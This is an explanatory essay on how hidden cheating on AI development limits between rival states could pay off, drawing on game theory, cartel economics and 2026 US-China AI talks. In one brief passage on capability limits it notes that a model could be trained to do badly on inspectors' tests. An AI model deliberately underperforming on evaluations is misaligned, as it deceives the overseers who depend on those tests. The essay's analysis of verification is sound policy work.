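# Undetected cheating on AI limits and the lasting advantage it can bring

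## What counts as cheating on an AI limit?

An AI limit is an agreed cap or pause on the development of artificial intelligence. The parties, usually states, promise not to train models above some size, build systems with certain abilities, or pursue certain kinds of research. A party cheats when it breaches the limit and hides the breach. A state that announces it is leaving the agreement and starts training again is not cheating in this sense. It may do just as much harm, but its rival knows the same day and can respond. A hidden breach gives the cheater time to advance while its rival is still held back by the limit.

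In some agreements, a period of undetected cheating matters little in the end. A member of a price cartel who secretly undercuts the others earns extra profit until they notice, and the cartel can then start again from roughly where it stood. Cheating on an AI limit may have more lasting effects, because a model that a state trained in secret still exists after its rival finds out, and the engineers keep what they learned while training it.

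Suppose two rival states, A and B, have strong AI industries. Both fear what the next generation of models could do, whether in the other's hands or under nobody's control. They agree to a pause, under which neither will train a model with more computation than the largest one to date until both consent. No court can force either state to comply. Some months later, A starts a larger training run in a data centre that B does not know about. This is a covert project, and most of what follows depends on how long it runs before B finds it.

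### What a limit can restrict

The pause between A and B restricts training compute. Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, run and improve models, and it has the advantage of being physical, since it requires chips, buildings and power lines. A common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations per training run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run typically achieves about 40% of that. A run at the ceiling would then need about 29,000 H100e for 100 days, or about 8,000 for a year. A cheater could therefore use fewer chips for longer, and the smaller site may be easier to hide.

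Besides using a secret building, A could use a declared data centre for an undeclared run, split one run into pieces that each fall under the ceiling, or rent chips in a third country. The United States has already faced the rental problem in its export controls. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. An inspector who counted only the chips on A's own soil would miss any that A rented abroad.

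A limit on capability comes closer to what the parties fear. It might forbid any model that can carry out AI research without human help or break into well-defended computer networks. A can then leave its chips in plain view, but it has to hide how capable its model is. It could keep its best model away from the inspectors and show them a weaker one, or train the model to do badly on the tests. Accidental breaches are also more likely under this kind of limit, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and B may be unable to tell these breaches from deliberate ones.

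Limits on research are probably the hardest to police. If A and B ban work on more efficient training methods, a small team with a modest number of chips might break the ban in an ordinary office, and nobody can confiscate the idea they produce. More efficient methods also weaken limits on compute, because a method that halves the computation needed for a given ability lets A stay under the limit and still pull ahead. Whether A has then cheated depends on what the agreement covers. If it caps only compute, A has not broken it, though B has reason to complain.

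An AI limit in this sense is a form of mutual restraint, in which each rival keeps to the limit because it expects the other to do so, and expects a response if it breaks the limit. A company's own promise to slow down does not count. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in September 2026 that they would slow development, but each company made its own decision and can reverse it.

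### The prisoners' dilemma

The standard model of A and B's position is the prisoners' dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from Albert Tucker's story of two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

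In this model of the pause, each state either restrains itself or cheats. Each cell in the table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The values are invented.

| | B restrains | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by cheating. Cheating is better for A either way, and since the table is symmetric, it is better for B too. So both cheat and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained.

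The result depends on the 5, and people who disagree about AI agreements are often disagreeing about that number. Anyone who thinks that secretly rushing to build more powerful AI would probably end in disaster for the state that does it should use a lower number. If it is 2, the game is no longer a prisoners' dilemma, because a state has a reason to cheat only if it expects its rival to cheat. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, described both incentives to ABC News, saying that each government has an interest in avoiding a catastrophe and that each has professed the value of AI for global competition. Hidden cheating is a problem in either game. In the stag hunt, a state that cannot see what its rival is doing may cheat because it fears being the only one that held back.

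### Why repeated play helps

A and B face this choice every year, and each can make its conduct next year depend on what the other did this year. Suppose each restrains itself as long as the other has, but returns permanently to unrestricted development after any breach.

If A keeps to the pause, it gets 3 every year. If it cheats, it gets 5 in the first year, but B notices and both get 1 every year after that. Cheating puts A 2 ahead after one year. After two years both options have given A a total of 6, and each further year leaves the cheater another 2 behind.

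How much the later years count depends on A's patience. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a unit of payoff next year is worth to A today. A patient state has a δ close to 1, or equivalently a low discount rate. Cheating gives A an extra 2 now but reduces its payoff by 2 in every later year. Today, those losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ). A has reason to keep the pause when this sum is at least 2. With these payoffs, that happens when δ is at least ½, meaning that A cares about next year at least half as much as about this one.

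The argument needs no outside enforcer, because B can respond to cheating by resuming its own development. The punishment can also be temporary, with a return to the pause afterward, but this milder threat deters cheating only if the parties are more patient.

Repeated play makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat every year, cheating every year is still the best reply, so A and B have to settle on mutual restraint and trust each other to keep to it. Restraint also requires that the game have no known last round. In a known final year, A would have nothing to lose by cheating. B would foresee this and have no reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. This matters for AI because a state that expected one more secret advance to settle the rivalry would face something close to a last round.

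The arithmetic depends on two further assumptions, both of which can be wrong: that B sees A's breach within the year, and that A has no advantage over B once B has responded.

### Lag, delay and window

In practice, B has imperfect monitoring, which means it sees only delayed, partial or noisy signs of what A is doing. It may miss a real project for years, or mistake an ordinary data centre for a covert one and punish a breach that never happened. Three intervals describe what happens when the breach is real.

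The detection lag runs from the start of cheating to its discovery. The response delay runs from discovery to a countermeasure that takes effect, whether B resumes its own training, cuts off A's supply of chips or does something more drastic. The response window is the time from the start of cheating to the point after which no response restores B's position. For A and B, with invented numbers, the timeline might look like this:

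| Month | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A starts its covert project | All the clocks start except the response delay |
| 9 | B discovers the project | Detection lag: 9 months |
| 14 | B's countermeasure takes effect | Response delay: 5 months |
| 18 | Last moment at which a response can restore B's position | Response window: 18 months |

B's countermeasure arrives in time here, with four months to spare. A countermeasure is in time only if the lag plus the delay does not exceed the window. If B had found the project in month 15, its countermeasure would have arrived in month 20, two months too late. The response can therefore fail even if intelligence agencies discover the project within the window.

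The response delay is easy to underestimate. It includes the weeks B's officials spend arguing over whether the evidence is good enough, and the months it takes to bring chips out of storage and rehire researchers who have taken other jobs. A state that has followed the pause carefully may therefore be slow to restart its AI work.

The length of the window depends on the accrual rate, which is how fast undetected cheating adds to A's lead in AI capability, and on what happens to that lead once B resumes development. If B can always catch up, the window never closes, and late discovery leaves B worse off for some years, but not permanently. The cartel is roughly in that position. If A's secret model helps A build the next one faster than B can follow, the window may be short.

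Suppose A's lead persists after B discovers the cheating, so A keeps collecting 4 a year instead of dropping to 1. Cheating then gives A more than restraint would in the first year and every year after it. B's threat to resume development no longer deters A. Patience had sustained the pause, but now the more A values future gains, the more reason it has to break the pause. Real cases presumably lie between a lead that vanishes on discovery and one that lasts forever. What happens to mutual restraint when the cheater keeps some or all of its gains after discovery, and how quickly must its rival discover the cheating for restraint to survive?

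### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are the obvious candidates for A and B, but they have no AI limit to cheat on. During Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Donald Trump's preferred term for the technology. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses the term "dialogue on artificial intelligence".

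Neither side presented this as a step towards a cap. Before the summit Trump said of the technology, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Afterwards his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

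The incident channel would do little against cheating even if it worked perfectly, because it carries only what a government chooses to report, and a government is very unlikely to report a covert project. It might help with false alarms by letting A quickly explain something that looks to B like a breach. Two days before the leaders met again in November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

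US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American agenda on November 10. He expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be useful groundwork for a capability limit. But the dialogue did not include a commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

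Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that sought to control the technology. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the official Chinese account by 杨 and 王 (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention a cap, pause or inspection.

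Bessent reported the most specific result on November 20, when he said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. That restricts how armies use AI but not how it is developed. It would also be very hard to check from outside, and neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). AsiaOne reported that in the same interview Bessent called the American labs' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests that the United States means to stay ahead.

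As of early December 2026, no public agreement between the United States and China limits AI development, so inspectors have nothing to verify. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main unfinished business.

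## Why can cartels survive hidden cheating?

No AI limit is in force between the leading states, so nobody has data on how they would cheat on one. Economists have studied a similar problem in price cartels, groups of firms that agree to charge more than they would if they competed. Many countries outlaw such agreements, and even where they are legal, the members usually cannot take a cheater to court. Each member is also tempted to undercut the others in secret, yet many cartels have lasted for years.

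### How firms discover a secret discount

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats policing a cartel as a problem of information. Once the other members learn of a price cut, they will match it, and the cut stops bringing in extra business. A member therefore gains only from cuts that stay secret, so enforcing the agreement mostly means finding them.

Cheating on a large scale is hard to hide. If a rival has a 1% chance of discovering each secret discount, a firm that gives 100 discounts has a 63% chance of exposure. With 1,000 discounts, exposure is practically certain. A sensible cheater will therefore favour a few large buyers. Stigler predicted that cartels would hold up better when selling to small customers than to large ones, and better still when selling to governments, which open sealed bids in public and so reveal each seller's price.

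When nobody reports a discount, cartel members have to infer it from the customers they lose. Customers also leave for ordinary reasons, so a few losses prove little. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game with a die that may be unfair. Suppose a player expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20. Chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about 8% of the time. For 40 losses in 100 rounds the figure is about 2%, and for 400 in 1,000 it is less than one in a billion. The player loses at the same rate in all three cases but needs many rounds to be sure the die is unfair. Even an attentive cartel may therefore take time to detect cheating.

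Stigler calculated how much business a cheater could win before the other firms grew suspicious. In one case, ten firms share 100 customers, each of whom has a 90% chance of staying with the same supplier from one round of purchases to the next. A firm that takes a little business from each of its nine rivals can increase its sales by about 50% if each rival looks only at its own losses, but by only about 29% if the nine pool their records. These results assume that firms infer cheating from a pattern that would arise by chance about one time in ten. If they required stronger evidence, the cheater could win more business before they suspected it.

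Cheaters and buyers can both make the evidence of cheating less reliable. Stigler expected a cheater to disguise a discount as better terms on something other than price and, if caught, to blame a disobedient subordinate. He also expected buyers to invent offers to see whether other sellers would match them. A cartel that detects cheating slowly can protect itself by setting a price only a little above the competitive one, which reduces the gain from cheating but also the members' gain from having a cartel.

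Stigler's own evidence for the theory was weak. In US steel sales from 1939, the products with the most varied prices also had the largest average discounts. Stigler read this as a sign that sellers cut prices more where they know less about the market. But the same pattern would appear if sellers gave some customers large discounts and others none, even if every seller knew about the discounts. Stigler considered the evidence fairly favourable to the theory but not strong support for it.

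### How long a lag can a cartel tolerate?

In *Price Strategies to Promote Cartel Stability* (1965), Daniel Orr and Paul MacAvoy asked how a cartel's loyal members should set their prices to make cheating unprofitable when they learn of it only after a delay. The basic trade-off can be shown in a few lines of algebra.

Suppose a member earns c a year while everyone complies, d a year while it cheats undetected, and n a year after the cartel has broken down, where d > c > n. The other members return permanently to competition T years after the cheating begins, where T includes the time they take to discover it and respond. With a discount rate of r, a unit of profit t years from now is worth exp(−rt) today.

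A firm that always complies has a stream of profit worth c/r today. A firm that starts cheating now collects d until year T and n from then on, which is worth

d(1 − exp(−rT))/r + n·exp(−rT)/r.

Complying pays if c/r is at least as large as this sum. Multiplying both sides by r and rearranging gives the condition

exp(−rT) ≥ (d − c)/(d − n).

The numerator on the right is the extra profit per year from cheating, and the denominator is how far the cheater's yearly profit falls when the others find out. The longest lag at which complying still pays is ln((d − n)/(d − c))/r.

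If c = 10, d = 15, n = 5 and r = 0.1, the right-hand side is 5/10, or ½, so the cartel can tolerate a lag of up to ln(2)/0.1, or about 6.9 years.

| Detection lag | Value today of cheating | Value today of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 59.5 | 100 |
| 5 years | 89.3 | 100 |
| 6.93 years | 100 | 100 |
| 10 years | 113.2 | 100 |

The invented payoffs for the AI pause between states A and B give the same threshold, since (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) is also ½.

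The cartel can tolerate a lag of nearly seven years partly because the cheater's extra profit stops on the day of discovery. Another reason is that the cheater's profit falls to 5 whether the others catch it in the first month or the sixth year, so a longer lag delays the punishment but doesn't weaken it. The formula would no longer apply if the cheater kept its advantage after discovery, or if it had used the years before discovery to build capacity that helped it through a price war.

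Under these assumptions, a cartel can tolerate any fixed lag if its firms are patient enough. Halving the discount rate to 5% doubles the longest tolerable lag to 13.9 years, and a rate of 1% raises it to 69 years. As r approaches zero, the left side of the condition approaches 1, while the right side stays below 1 because a firm earns less after a breakdown than in a working cartel. A very patient firm gives little weight to a few years of extra profit compared with everything that comes after.

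The example also assumes that the members never restore the cartel after they discover cheating. If they instead compete for five years and then restore it, the penalty is lighter, and the longest lag the cartel can survive falls from 6.9 years to about 3.3.

Uncertainty about the lag has the opposite effect. Suppose the cheater has the same small chance of being discovered each month. If profits are as in the original example and the cartel breaks down permanently on discovery, complying pays as long as the average lag is no more than 10 years. The cheater might go undiscovered for 15 years, but profits that far off are worth little today, and the others might instead find out in the first year. Inspections at unpredictable times can therefore deter cheating in a cartel better than certain discovery at a fixed date, even if the average lag is the same.

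### Price wars when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a cartel whose members, unlike those discussed so far, never learn whether anyone cheated. Each firm knows its own output but not the others'. All of them see the market price, but it can fall either because a firm produced too much or because demand was weak.

The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all produce at competitive levels for a fixed period, then restrict output again. A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more today but raises the chance of a price war. At the agreed output, the extra profit must exactly equal the added expected loss from a price war, so that no firm wants to produce more.

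In this equilibrium nobody cheats, and the firms can work that out. When weak demand pushes the price below the trigger, they still fight a price war, even though each firm knows that the others didn't cheat. If they ignored the low price, they would have no reason to fear the next one, and producing too much would become profitable.

The false alarms have a cost that can be calculated. Let q be the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a normal period, and let normal production resume K periods after that happens. As before, δ is what a unit of profit next period is worth now. If c and n now stand for a firm's expected profit per period in normal times and in price wars, the firm's place in the cartel is worth

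n/(1 − δ) + (c − n)/(1 − δ + q(δ − δᴷ)).

The first term is what the firm would earn by competing forever, and the second is what the cartel adds. The second term is largest when there are no false alarms (q = 0), and it shrinks as price wars become more frequent or longer.

In Green and Porter's example, a period is a week, q is 0.025 and K is 11, so price wars break out about once a year and last ten weeks. The firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars, so if they value next week's profit almost as much as this week's, they keep about four-fifths of the extra profit the cartel could have earned without price wars. They can also accept somewhat lower profits in normal times in exchange for fewer or shorter price wars. Stigler's cartel with slow detection made a similar compromise by setting a lower price.

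A and B would be doing the equivalent if they suspended the pause for a time whenever signs of a covert project passed an agreed level, even if both believed that neither had cheated. A cartel can afford this because a price war costs it some profit and then ends. Two states that resumed AI development for a few months would still have the resulting models when the pause restarted.

### The railroad cartel

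Green and Porter thought their model fitted the American railroads of the 1880s, whose main cartel was the Joint Executive Committee. The committee set rates for rail freight, including grain, between the Midwest and the East Coast. Economists have studied it repeatedly, in large part because it left weekly records.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used these records for 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads had alternated between cooperation and competition, or whether changes in costs and demand alone explained the movement of prices and quantities. Porter rejected the second explanation. The estimates were close to the figures in Green and Porter's example, with about one price war a year lasting about ten weeks.

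The theory predicts switches of this kind, but they could have other causes. In a rival theory by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, firms can observe demand and are most tempted to cheat when it is high, so the cartel has to lower its price during booms to keep its members from cheating. Ellison (1994) compared the two theories on the railroad data, while also looking for signs of secret price cuts, and found some support for Green and Porter's. That makes it more likely that the railroads' price wars helped to hold the cartel together, though other explanations remain possible.

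The railroads are a doubtful example of a successful cartel. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveyed case studies of cartels in 19 industries and found that the Joint Executive Committee was the least stable. Its three episodes of cooperation lasted 1.7 years on average. This differs from Porter's account partly because economists who regard a price war as a punishment count one long cartel, while others count several short ones. But the paper also reports that each of the northern railroads' agreements eventually broke down because of new competitors or secret cheating.

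Debt may have contributed to the railroad cartel's breakdowns. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railroads, which had borrowed heavily, with the express delivery firms of the same period, which were all creditors. The express cartel had no breakdowns in those years. A firm that needs cash to pay its lenders may care much more about this year's profit than about later profits, which means a high r in the compliance condition. But the comparison covers only two cartels, and they differed in other ways.

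### The Sugar Institute

The best inside evidence on cheating comes from the Sugar Institute, a trade association through which American refiners coordinated from the late 1920s to the mid-1930s. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied notes of its weekly meetings for *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001). The refiners agreed to announce their prices openly and to stop offering special terms to favoured customers, but they did not agree on a price or on quotas. Because there were fewer ways to hide a discount, each firm could see more easily what the others were charging.

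The refiners still cheated, which firms in Green and Porter's model never do. When one did, the others usually responded mildly and did not abandon the whole agreement. They used the meetings to hear accusations, decide whether a breach had occurred and explain moves that might otherwise look like one. Innocent firms could clear themselves before anyone started a price war, so the refiners did not have to punish every suspicious sign, as Green and Porter's firms must.

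Talking worked for the refiners partly because they could check much of what they heard against published prices and trade reports. It also helped that a small breach did little damage, so a mild response was enough. In the incident channel between the United States and China, the two sides would have no published prices to check each other's claims against.

### How long cartels last and why they end

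Levenstein and Suslow also compared studies that cover many cartels at once, from American price-fixing cases to Japanese export cartels. The average duration in these studies ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, but many cartels collapse within a year while others survive for decades. Producers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, fixed prices only from January to November 1990, because one major firm refused to cooperate. The makers of sorbates, which are food preservatives, ran a cartel from 1979 to 1997.

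The samples of cartels are far from random. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) counted more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, but nobody knows how many others escaped notice or how long those lasted. Historians also tend to write about long-lived or eventful cartels. The 19 industries in the case studies had 50 cartel episodes, with a median duration of 6 years, but a few very long-lived cartels raised the average to 14.

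Cheating ends cartels less often than Stigler's theory might suggest. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that cartels sometimes break up because of cheating or poor monitoring, but more often fail because high prices attract new competitors or members cannot agree on new terms when conditions change. This is roughly what we would expect from the compliance condition if firms notice lost customers within months and can tolerate a lag of several years.

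Cheating may still be a serious problem. Cartels that could not control it may never have formed, and the successful ones put a lot of effort into monitoring. In seven of the 19 industries, the members sold through a joint agency, so individual firms did not set their own prices. European cardboard makers sent their orders, production and sales figures to a Swiss company that combined them and returned the totals. The makers of graphite electrodes, which steel mills use to melt scrap, had an informal rule that a firm caught cheating might have to give up sales elsewhere.

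Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, estimated what raised the risk of a breakdown in a set of recent international cartels, separating cartels that the authorities closed down from those that fell apart by themselves. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were significantly more likely to fall apart, which led them to conclude that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that price wars are a normal way of keeping a cartel together. But the finding does not prove that retaliation destroys cartels, since firms that are already quarrelling probably retaliate more. A threat of retaliation can also work without appearing in the data, if it is convincing enough that no firm cheats.

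*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* also supports the theory that patience helps cartels last. It found that changes in the members' own discount rates had a significant effect on how long a cartel lasted, but market interest rates did not. A firm in financial trouble may decide that it cannot wait for next year's cartel profits, even when other firms can borrow cheaply.

When a cartel collapses, its members can often form another. Sulphur producers set up cartels in 1907, 1922, 1934 and 1947, which lasted 3, 10, 5 and 11 years. Sugar producers formed seven between 1926 and 1978. Some industries seem to have learned from each attempt and made the next one last longer, but Levenstein and Suslow found no such pattern in sugar.

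## What changes when the gains from cheating last?

The cartel's compliance condition assumes that a cheater keeps no advantage once the others respond. If a cheating state can keep a lead in AI, the longest tolerable lag shortens, in the worst case from almost seven years to about one. The model below is deliberately simple and its payoffs are invented, so its numbers can't be used to estimate how long a real agreement would last, but it helps show which quantities matter and how they interact.

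### Adding a lead to the condition

In the notation of the cartel model, a party earns c a year while everyone complies, d while it cheats undetected, and n once the rival's response takes effect after T years. The discount rate is r.

Now suppose that state A's covert project also builds a lead over state B, at a steady g units a year. By year T the lead is gT. From then on, each unit of lead is worth an extra b a year to A, but B is developing AI again too, so the lead shrinks at rate k. After another t years, the lead is gT·exp(−kt).

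An income that starts at 1 a year and shrinks at rate k is worth 1/(r + k) when it begins. At year T, then, A's lead is worth bgT/(r + k), and competition without a lead is worth n/r. Discounting both to the start and adding what A earned before the response gives the value today of cheating:

d(1 − exp(−rT))/r + exp(−rT)[n/r + bgT/(r + k)].

Complying is worth c/r. Multiplying both by r, complying pays if

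c ≥ d(1 − exp(−rT)) + exp(−rT)[n + bgT·r/(r + k)].

If b is zero, the lead is worthless and the condition reduces to the cartel condition. The fraction r/(r + k) is the value of a decaying lead divided by the value of a permanent one of the same initial size. It equals 1 if the lead never decays, and it gets smaller as decay gets faster.

Take the cartel's numbers, c = 10, d = 15, n = 5 and r = 0.1, and let bg = 4. Each year of secret work then adds 4 a year to A's later income. A might, for example, gain eight months of lead per year of cheating, with each month of lead worth 0.5 a year. The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on how fast the lead decays:

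| Decay rate of the lead | Time for the lead to halve | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| No lead (the cartel) | – | 6.9 years |
| k = 2 | 4 months | 5.8 years |
| k = 0.5 | 17 months | 3.9 years |
| k = 0.1 | 7 years | 2.0 years |
| k = 0 | Never | 1.1 years |

When the gains from cheating last, a longer lag before the response both delays the punishment and reduces it. If a state spends a year secretly building a permanent lead, its payoff falls only from 10 a year to 9 when its rival responds, whereas a cartel member's would fall to 5. With another year of secrecy, the state's payoff would not fall at all.

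Unpredictable inspections also lose much of their advantage. Suppose B's response comes at random, at an average rate of m a year, so that the average lag is 1/m. Averaging the value of cheating over all possible lags turns the condition into

c ≥ (rd + mn)/(r + m) + bg·rm/[(r + m)²(r + k)].

If the lead is permanent, the longest tolerable average lag before discovery is 1.2 years, barely more than the 1.1 years for discovery on a fixed date. For the cartel, the figures were 10 and 6.9 years. The possibility of escaping notice for 15 years and building a very large lead makes cheating more attractive to a state.

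### Why patience may not help

A patient enough cartel could tolerate any fixed lag. Whether the same is true of states depends on whether the lead decays. These are the longest tolerable lags, in years, at different discount rates:

| Discount rate | No lead | Decaying lead (k = 0.5) | Permanent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.10 |
| 5% | 13.9 | 7.5 | 1.17 |
| 1% | 69 | 36 | 1.23 |
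| Approaching zero | No limit | No limit | 1.25 |

As r approaches zero, exp(−rT) approaches 1 and the condition becomes c ≥ n + bgT·r/(r + k). If the lead decays at all, the fraction also approaches zero, leaving c ≥ n, which is true by assumption. A very patient state would therefore not give up the agreement, because a decaying lead brings in a finite total, while ending the agreement loses the state 5 a year permanently. After four years of cheating at k = 0.5, for example, A's lead would bring in a total of 32, on top of the extra 20 it earned in secret.

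If the lead is permanent, the fraction stays at 1 however patient A is, and A has reason to comply only if T is at most (c − n)/(bg). With these numbers, that limit is 5/4 years, or 15 months. After cheating for 15 months, A does as well in open competition with its lead as it did under the agreement, so B's threat to resume development no longer deters it.

Beyond that point, greater patience makes cheating more attractive. If B takes two years to respond, A earns 13 a year instead of 10 forever afterwards. Cheating is then worth 34 more to A than complying at a discount rate of 10%, and 304 more at 1%. An additional one-off penalty of 50, such as a round of sanctions, would deter A at the 10% rate but not at 1%.

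For very patient states, the limit applies to the size of the lead, however long it took to build. The limit is gT ≤ (c − n)/b, which allows a lead of up to ten months if each month is worth 0.5 a year. A small project that gains two months of lead a year reaches this limit after five years, and a large one that gains eight months a year reaches it after 15 months. B can therefore take longer to find small projects than large ones.

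The limit also depends on n, the value of unrestricted competition. If both sides think an open AI race would be disastrous, n is low and they can tolerate a longer lag. Lowering n from 5 to 0 doubles the limit to two and a half years. This holds only if A expects its lead to offer little protection from the disaster. If A thinks being far ahead would let it develop AI more carefully, b is higher and the limit is shorter again.

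The same reasoning appears in the study of war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that two rivals may fight even if both are rational and neither misunderstands the other. Settling peacefully means smaller losses today. But if an advantage over the opponent carries over into the future, the rewards of winning compound, and settling means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, reach a similar result in a model with no final period, where the adversaries cannot enforce long-term contracts on arms. Both papers concern open fighting, which can destroy much of what the two sides are competing for, whereas secret cheating may destroy less and so be more tempting.

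### Positions that nobody can leave

The argument that repeated play can sustain restraint belongs to a family of results that game theorists call folk theorems. Roughly, any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure against hostile opponents can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

The original folk theorems assume that the players face the same game in every round. In a stochastic game, a generalisation that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, the payoffs in each round depend on the current position, which the players' actions can change. A's lead over B is such a position. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that very patient players can sustain the same kind of cooperation in many of these games as in ordinary repeated ones, even though they have many more ways to deviate.

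The theorem assumes that where the players start does not affect what they can achieve in the long run or what each can secure for itself, as Renault and Ziliotto (2014) explain in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*. This holds, for example, if the game is irreducible, meaning that no single player can permanently stop it from returning to an earlier position.

*The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) gives the example of firms that gain know-how with each sale and sometimes lose it through "organizational forgetting", so a firm that gets ahead may fall back. If A's lead works the same way, A and B will eventually be level again, and sufficiently patient players care mostly about the long run. The same is true in the simple model, where a decaying lead stops mattering as r approaches zero.

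Fudenberg and Yamamoto also show that a folk theorem still holds for irreducible games with noisy evidence, if all the players see the same imperfect signals and the signals are informative enough to distinguish one player's deviations from another's. So poor monitoring would not by itself rule out restraint between two very patient states whose leads always fade. But intelligence agencies usually keep their evidence to themselves, so the assumption of shared signals is doubtful for A and B.

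A permanent lead violates the assumption about the distant future, because the game can then reach a position that nobody can leave. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-off game can be rewritten as the first round of an endless one. For example, two players might face the prisoners' dilemma once, with the result fixing their payoffs in all later rounds. The game lasts forever, but neither player can later reward or punish what the other did in the first round. Both therefore cheat, however patient they are, just as they would in a round they knew was the last.

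Restraint can still hold even though the theorem does not apply. In the numerical example, A and B can sustain the agreement despite a permanent lead if the response to cheating takes effect within about a year. But they cannot rely on patience to make up for slow detection.

In games with irreversible moves, greater patience may not help steadily. In one of Renault and Ziliotto's examples, the first player can either take ½ at once, leaving the other with nothing, or continue. The second player can then also secure ½ by stopping. Since the total never exceeds 1, the two will go on only if each can expect exactly ½. They can share the total equally only if the first player collects everything for a whole number of rounds, N, and an irreversible move then gives everything to the second player forever. The shares are equal only when δᴺ = ½, where δ is the present value of a unit of payoff in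 the next round. That holds at δ = 0.5, 0.707, 0.794 and so on towards 1. At every value in between, the first player stops immediately. This example depends on exact payoffs, but Renault and Ziliotto also construct a more elaborate game in which a similar result survives small changes to the payoffs.

Results that hold for very patient players call for caution for another reason. In Dutta's theorem, players become so patient that they hardly care how long the game takes to leave its current position. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, instead let players act more and more often while keeping the discount rate and the speed of change fixed. Their framework allows for positions that nobody can leave, such as a market permanently captured by the first firm to make a breakthrough. The outcomes players can sustain then usually depend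 on where they start.

This probably describes governments better. A lead that halves every seven years fades, but a government with a discount rate of 10% would care a great deal about those seven years. In the first table, that government could tolerate a lag of two years, which is much closer to the result for a permanent lead than to the result for the cartel.

### When the lead compounds

So far each year of cheating has added the same amount to A's lead. If A uses its secret models to build better ones, the lead may grow faster the larger it gets.

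Let g now stand for a growth rate. Both states start with a capability of 1, and the agreement holds B there while A's capability grows to exp(gt) after t years. A's lead is then exp(gt) − 1. B discovers the project at random at rate m, and for simplicity responds at once. The average lead at discovery is

∫₀^∞ m·exp(−mt)[exp(gt) − 1]dt = m/(m − g) − 1 = g/(m − g),

provided that m is greater than g. If g is equal to m or higher, the integral is infinite and the expected lead has no bound. The chance that the project is still secret shrinks over time, but the lead grows at least as fast as that chance shrinks.

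If A's capability doubles every six months, g is ln(2)/0.5, or about 1.39 a year. The average lag must then stay below 1/g, which is about 8.7 months.

| Average detection lag | Expected lead at discovery (starting capability = 1) |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 |
| 6 months | 2.3 |
| 8 months | 12.2 |
| 8.7 months or more | No bound |

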